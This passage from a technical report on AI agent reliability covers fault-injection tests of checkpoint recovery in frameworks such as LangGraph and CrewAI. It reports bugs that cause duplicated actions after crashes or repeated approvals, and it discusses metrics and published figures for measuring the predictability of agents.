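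The two positions are mostly compatible. Every approval request takes some of the user's attention, while a stop button takes none until it is needed. But a stop button helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and an agent can send an email in a second. A background run therefore needs both a working stop button and approval requests before its few irreversible actions. If it continues overnight, someone other than the sleeping user also needs the authority to stop it and a way to find it without its identifier.

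## Testing recovery and measuring predictability

Most runs never use their recovery code, so a bug in it can go unnoticed until a machine fails and the client pays twice. Testers therefore cause failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, timing-dependent or unsafe to wait for in a live system.

### A test for the dataset order

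To test the order at step 6 of the battery run, the tester replaces the seller with a simulated one that keeps its own record of orders and charges. This record has to be separate from the task manager's log, because a faulty manager can charge the card twice and still have a log that looks correct. In the first round, the tester also replaces the model with recorded responses from a normal run. The requested steps are then the same in every test, so any difference in the seller's record comes from the recovery code.

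| Fault | How to cause it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash before the order | Kill the worker after it writes "about to order" but before it sends the request | One order, sent by the new worker |
| Crash during the order | Kill the worker after the seller charges the card but before the reply arrives | One order, because the new worker reuses the key or checks the seller's list |
| Crash after the order | Kill the worker after it records the confirmation | One order, and no further request to the seller |
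| Lost reply | Let the seller charge the card, then drop its reply | One order |
| Delayed request | Hold the request for ten minutes before the seller receives it | One order, even if an early check finds none |
| Repeated approval | Deliver the consultant's "yes" twice, first in succession and then at the same moment | One order |
| Frozen worker | Pause the worker until its lease has expired, then let it continue | One order, and the database rejects the old worker's late results |

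The tester has to kill the process, because raising an ordinary error inside the program is a weaker test. When Khan made one of two parallel steps in LangGraph fail with an error, a retry in the same process kept the finished step's result, but the resumed run repeated that step if the process had died instead.

Other kinds of step need the same treatment. If a worker crashes during a search, the new worker may repeat the search, but if it crashes after a model call, the new worker must use the recorded response. If the battery run writes one log entry before each step and one after, automated tests can kill the worker after each of the 240 entries. At ten seconds each, the tests take 40 minutes.

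Counting only duplicate actions misses other recovery failures. Xu also counts lost actions (the software reports success but the service has no record of the action), orphaned actions (the service has a record but the agent's log has no final entry) and outcomes that the software can't determine. When Xu removed the action log and the mechanisms that depend on it, the remaining safeguards prevented duplicates in all 300 trials. But all 170 actions in a related test were orphaned, and recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full system.

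Test results also depend on the type of action. When replies were lost or late, Xu's simpler systems always duplicated added alerts and ticket updates, but never changes of case status, because the service changed the status only if the case still had its old one. A tester who tried only the status change would have passed a system with no protection of its own against duplicates.

*Safe by Accident* (2026) addresses this problem by taking code written by a language model and crashing it under two configurations that differ only in a guarantee the library provides. If the code passes under only one, its protection comes from the library and could disappear if the settings change. These tests should therefore use the battery run's production settings, including LangGraph's mode for saving snapshots.

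The tester should also confirm that the run's own checks still work after a restore. According to CrewAI's documentation, a checkpoint doesn't include guardrails (checks on the agent's output) written as functions, so they don't run after a restore. CrewAI gives a warning when it writes such a checkpoint. If the consultant's developers had written the search for the word "draft" as a function, it would silently stop running once the run was restored after a crash.

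A second round uses a live model, which makes the comparison less exact. Kraishan found that fault-free runs of the same task often end differently, so one fault-free run is a poor baseline. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) used 8 to 13 fault-free runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones for each of 218 tasks. A developer with one agent and a few typical tasks could run each task a similar number of times.

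The live round should include wrong data as well as crashes. *AgentCheck* (2026) replays an agent's task and changes what its tools return. Across five combinations of model and harness, agents passed 92% of the tests with faults in tool execution but about 48% of those with poor data.

### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan's study, from August 2026, tests the frameworks themselves. It begins by defining what developers should be able to expect when a run resumes.

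| Property | Meaning | A violation in the battery run |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last recorded state | The new worker starts with an empty plan |
| Effect exactly-once | Pauses and crashes never repeat an outside action | The seller charges the card twice |
| Fork determinism | If someone returns to an approval and answers differently, the new branch follows the new answer | The consultant changes "yes" to "no", and the harness still places the order |
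| Checkpoint validity | The software rejects a malformed state instead of saving it | The software saves an unreadable note about Japan without a warning |
| Consume-once | A request for approval accepts one answer, and a repeat has no effect | The phone sends "yes" twice, and the harness orders twice |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved record always leads to the same decision about which steps to skip | One restore skips the order, and another from an identical record repeats it |

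Software that refused every resume would satisfy all six, so Khan adds that a run must eventually finish.

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict when the server receives a consultant's "yes" to the same request twice. The harness should ignore the second "yes" if the phone resent it after a bad connection, but should start a second branch of the run if the consultant wanted one. Khan proves that no software can respond correctly in both cases if the two messages are identical, and concludes that a resume message needs a label that distinguishes a repeat from a request for a new branch.

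To check that the six properties are compatible, Khan wrote a formal model of a system that satisfies them. A program examined every state the model could reach, 7.4 million in the largest case, and found no violation. Khan also has a machine-checked proof that covers runs of any size. The model and proof show that a correct system is possible, but they don't cover the frameworks, which needed separate tests.

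### Tests of five frameworks

Khan tested the frameworks without a language model, so a model could not have caused any duplicated side effect. Short Python functions with fixed outputs replaced the agent's steps. Steps with side effects added to a count kept outside the framework's own state, in the main tests by adding a row to a separate database. The test program killed the process once the framework had written a particular record, so the result didn't depend on chance timing.

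| Framework | Result on resuming |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | No repeats after a pause for approval, but repeated finished work after a crash |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated finished methods |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | No repeats with one recommended pattern. With another, it repeated the code before a pause, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Repeated nothing, but could not restore a run that had crashed inside a step |
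| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeated nothing in a narrower test, and rejected saved state that Khan had tampered with |

LangGraph repeated finished work even though its result was already in the database. The test made five writes to storage. Khan killed the process after each write in turn, and all four crashes before the final write led to repeated work. An order wrapped in a LangGraph "task" therefore still needs an idempotency key in this version, even though LangChain promised in its documentation that a resumed run would not repeat successful nodes.

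LangGraph also acted on the old answer when Khan returned to an approval and changed "yes" to "no", even though it saved the new answer. The same thing happened in all 80 runs with live Claude models.

CrewAI's failure was harder to detect. In Khan's test, the first method finished, CrewAI wrote a checkpoint, and the second method failed. When the run was restored, the first method ran again, even though CrewAI had promised to resume "without re-running completed work". The run's internal counter still ended at the correct total because CrewAI had rebuilt it from its starting value, so only the outside record showed that the action had happened twice.

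The most serious failure came when several processes answered the same LangGraph approval request at once. LangGraph ignored a repeated answer that arrived after the run had finished. But when 16 processes answered at the same time, the approved action ran 16 times, in all ten repetitions and with both databases Khan tried. Across 400 tests with 2 to 16 processes, the action ran 2,628 times out of a possible 2,640, when it should have run 400 times. No process reported an error, and the saved state afterwards showed only one branch.

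This happens because LangGraph doesn't record an approval as used until the approved step has finished, so a second answer that arrives while the step is running can trigger it again. When the step took two seconds, four answers spread over as much as a second all triggered it. In the battery run, the phone might resend the consultant's "yes" while the first worker is waiting for the seller. If another worker picks up the second message, the seller receives two orders. The seller would recognise the repeat only if it checked idempotency keys and the harness had built the key from the run and the step.

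These tests show that the faults exist in particular versions, but not how often users encounter them. Khan used very simple tasks and tested some frameworks more thoroughly than others. One person designed the properties, the tests and the repair.

### The repair and later releases

Khan built REMIT, a LangGraph add-on that lets only one process claim an approval. The first version made the claim when LangGraph saved the answer, so it rejected the second process only after that process had carried out the action. The working version makes the claim earlier, when a process loads the paused run. The database accepts only one claim for each checkpoint, so any other process fails before the step starts. With this version, the action happened exactly once in all ten tests with each database, and also when the two processes ran on different machines.

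Developers have to turn this protection on. LangGraph uses the same operation to resume and inspect a paused run, so a progress page could use up the consultant's approval unless its code marks the request as an inspection. REMIT also makes LangGraph follow a changed answer and reject a malformed state. Khan doesn't report that REMIT stops LangGraph from repeating finished work after a crash.

A durable execution engine is another option. DBOS 2.27.0 passed every part of the test Khan ran on it, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval. The difference would hardly matter in a run whose steps take a minute each.

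LangGraph has changed since these tests. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20, released on 5 November, added a strict resume mode that refuses stale answers and gave each approval request within a task its own identifier. These changes should help with repeated answers that arrive late. They may not stop two answers that arrive while the approved step is running, since version 1.2.9 had not yet marked the approval as used at that point. The release notes aren't detailed enough to tell, so a developer would need to repeat the test with simultaneous answers.

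LangChain's own test suite would not have found that problem. In September, a developer ran the suite on a checkpoint-saving component deliberately built to let any number of workers write to the same run, and the component got the top rating. According to the developer's forum post, *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, all 89 checks use a single writer.

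The post also reproduces the frozen-worker case. Worker A pauses during a model call, worker B takes over and finishes the run, and then A resumes and writes its own result. A's branch becomes the current one, so the saved run no longer matches the answer B has already delivered. A respondent called this "a real gap" and asked the developer to file a formal issue.

LangChain's documentation describes part of the risk, warning that a node restarts from its first line after an approval and that retrying a failed node can repeat an action that has already taken effect. It advises developers to put such actions after the approval and make them safe to repeat.

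CrewAI still promises in its documentation that a restored run skips completed tasks. Khan tested only its "flows", which are sequences of methods, so this may be true of its "crews", the teams of agents that are its main feature. In version 1.15.21, from September, CrewAI changed how it encodes checkpoint files (*Changelog*, 2026), but that wouldn't stop a method from running twice. Developers should assume that flows can still repeat work until their own tests show otherwise.

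### Predictable recovery and predictable behaviour

Recovery is predictable if the same log always leads to the same decision about what to skip, repeat or send to a person. Ordinary code makes this decision, so a test can establish predictability without running a model. A predictable decision can still be wrong. In Khan's tests, LangGraph made the same decision every time it recovered from the same record, and each time it repeated finished work.

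An agent behaves predictably if it takes similar actions and reaches similar results each time it gets the same task. Even perfect recovery can't guarantee this, because the model may produce different text from the same prompt.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of an agent's reliability. For the consistency of results, they run each task several times and let p be the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is

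(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task that always succeeds scores 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. A task that always fails also scores 1, so this figure means little without the success rate beside it. It also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0 in the long run, but with only five runs per task it averages 0.2.

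One further measure checks whether the agent uses the same kinds of action in the same proportions, and another checks whether it uses them in the same order. A third measures variation in cost and time as e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, but agents that solved a task in one run still often failed it in another. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied their order. Cost and time also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

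Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do a task. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their successors may do better. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and a different one might have produced more consistent results.

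The gap between an agent's chance of succeeding at least once and its chance of succeeding every time grows quickly with repeated runs. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, and each run is independent, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 99.97%, but the chance that all five succeed is 33%. The second figure matters to a consultant who orders the same kind of report every week, because the consultant needs every run to succeed.

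Rabanser and colleagues also made 20% of tool calls fail in a separate test and divided each agent's accuracy in that test by its normal accuracy. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1, and many handled technical faults better than reworded instructions. But this measure compares only accuracy, so on GAIA, which grades the final answer, an agent that repeated a payment while recovering could still get full marks.

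*ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, altered conditions and injected faults. It notes that older benchmarks such as AgentBench and SWE-bench use none of these.

### Whether recovery makes agents more predictable

Recovery makes it easier to predict when a run will finish. At a 1% failure rate, restarting the 120-step run after every failure takes an average of 234 steps, as calculated earlier, with a standard deviation of about 146. Saving every step cuts the average to 121 and the standard deviation to about 1. If nothing else varies, restarting scores 0.54 on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of variation in resources, and saving every step scores 0.99.

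Recovery's effect on results depends on how often the agent is right when nothing interrupts it. Suppose 30% of runs crash, and the agent gets a task right 90% of the time when it finishes. Perfect recovery raises its success rate from 63% to 90% and its consistency score from 0.07 to 0.64. If the agent is right only half the time when it finishes, recovery still raises its success rate, but its consistency score falls from 0.09 to 0. The user then gets more correct reports but is less able to predict whether the next one will be correct.

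Recovery can also add variation. Whenever a worker has the model redo a step, the agent may take a different path. Restoring an old snapshot can therefore add more variation than replaying the event log, because the agent has more steps to redo. Rewinding after a mistake differs from both, because the agent is supposed to take a new path.

With a complete log, people can explain an unexpected result by checking which page the agent read and what it concluded. Engineers can also replay the log to test a repair to the harness, but neither use makes the agent's behavior more consistent from one run to the next.

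The main danger is that recovery can make success scores look more consistent than the agent's actual effects. A manager that retries until the final report passes a check will deliver a good report nearly every time, but in some of those runs the agent may have ordered two datasets instead of one. In SecondChance, some runs passed the task's test with the original error still in place. CrewAI's counter is a smaller example of the same problem, since it showed the right total after a repeated action.

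Recovery makes it easier to predict whether a run will finish and how long it will take. It makes results more predictable only if the agent was already reliable, and it makes outside actions less predictable unless something prevents duplicates. Operators therefore have to measure the predictability of each separately.

### Figures an operator should publish

| Figure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
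| Correct results as a share of all accepted runs, with interrupted and uninterrupted runs listed separately | Whether recovered runs are worse than normal ones |
| Share of tasks on which all of five repeated runs succeed | Whether a user can rely on the next run |
| Share of interrupted runs that finish without a person's help, with the median and 95th-percentile recovery time | Whether recovery works, and how long it takes |
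| Duplicate, lost, orphaned and unresolved actions per 1,000, from the outside services' own records | Damage that a success rate can hide |
| Median and 95th-percentile cost and duration | How far a bill or a delivery time can vary |
| Errors found after delivery | Mistakes that no crash test can find |
| Software versions, settings, faults injected and number of distinct test cases | Whether anyone can repeat the measurement |

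A count of zero should be reported with the number of tests. If an operator finds no duplicates in 200 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15 in every 1,000 orders. Repeating the same few cases, as Xu's trials did, provides less evidence than running the same number of independent tests.

Operators also shouldn't combine all measures into one score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall figure because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time would still have a good average. They suggest minimum scores that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to real use, with stricter ones for agents that work without review. An agent that writes a correct report 90% of the time may be useful to a consultant who checks each report before sending it, but if the agent emails the reports to clients itself,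 one client in ten receives a wrong one.
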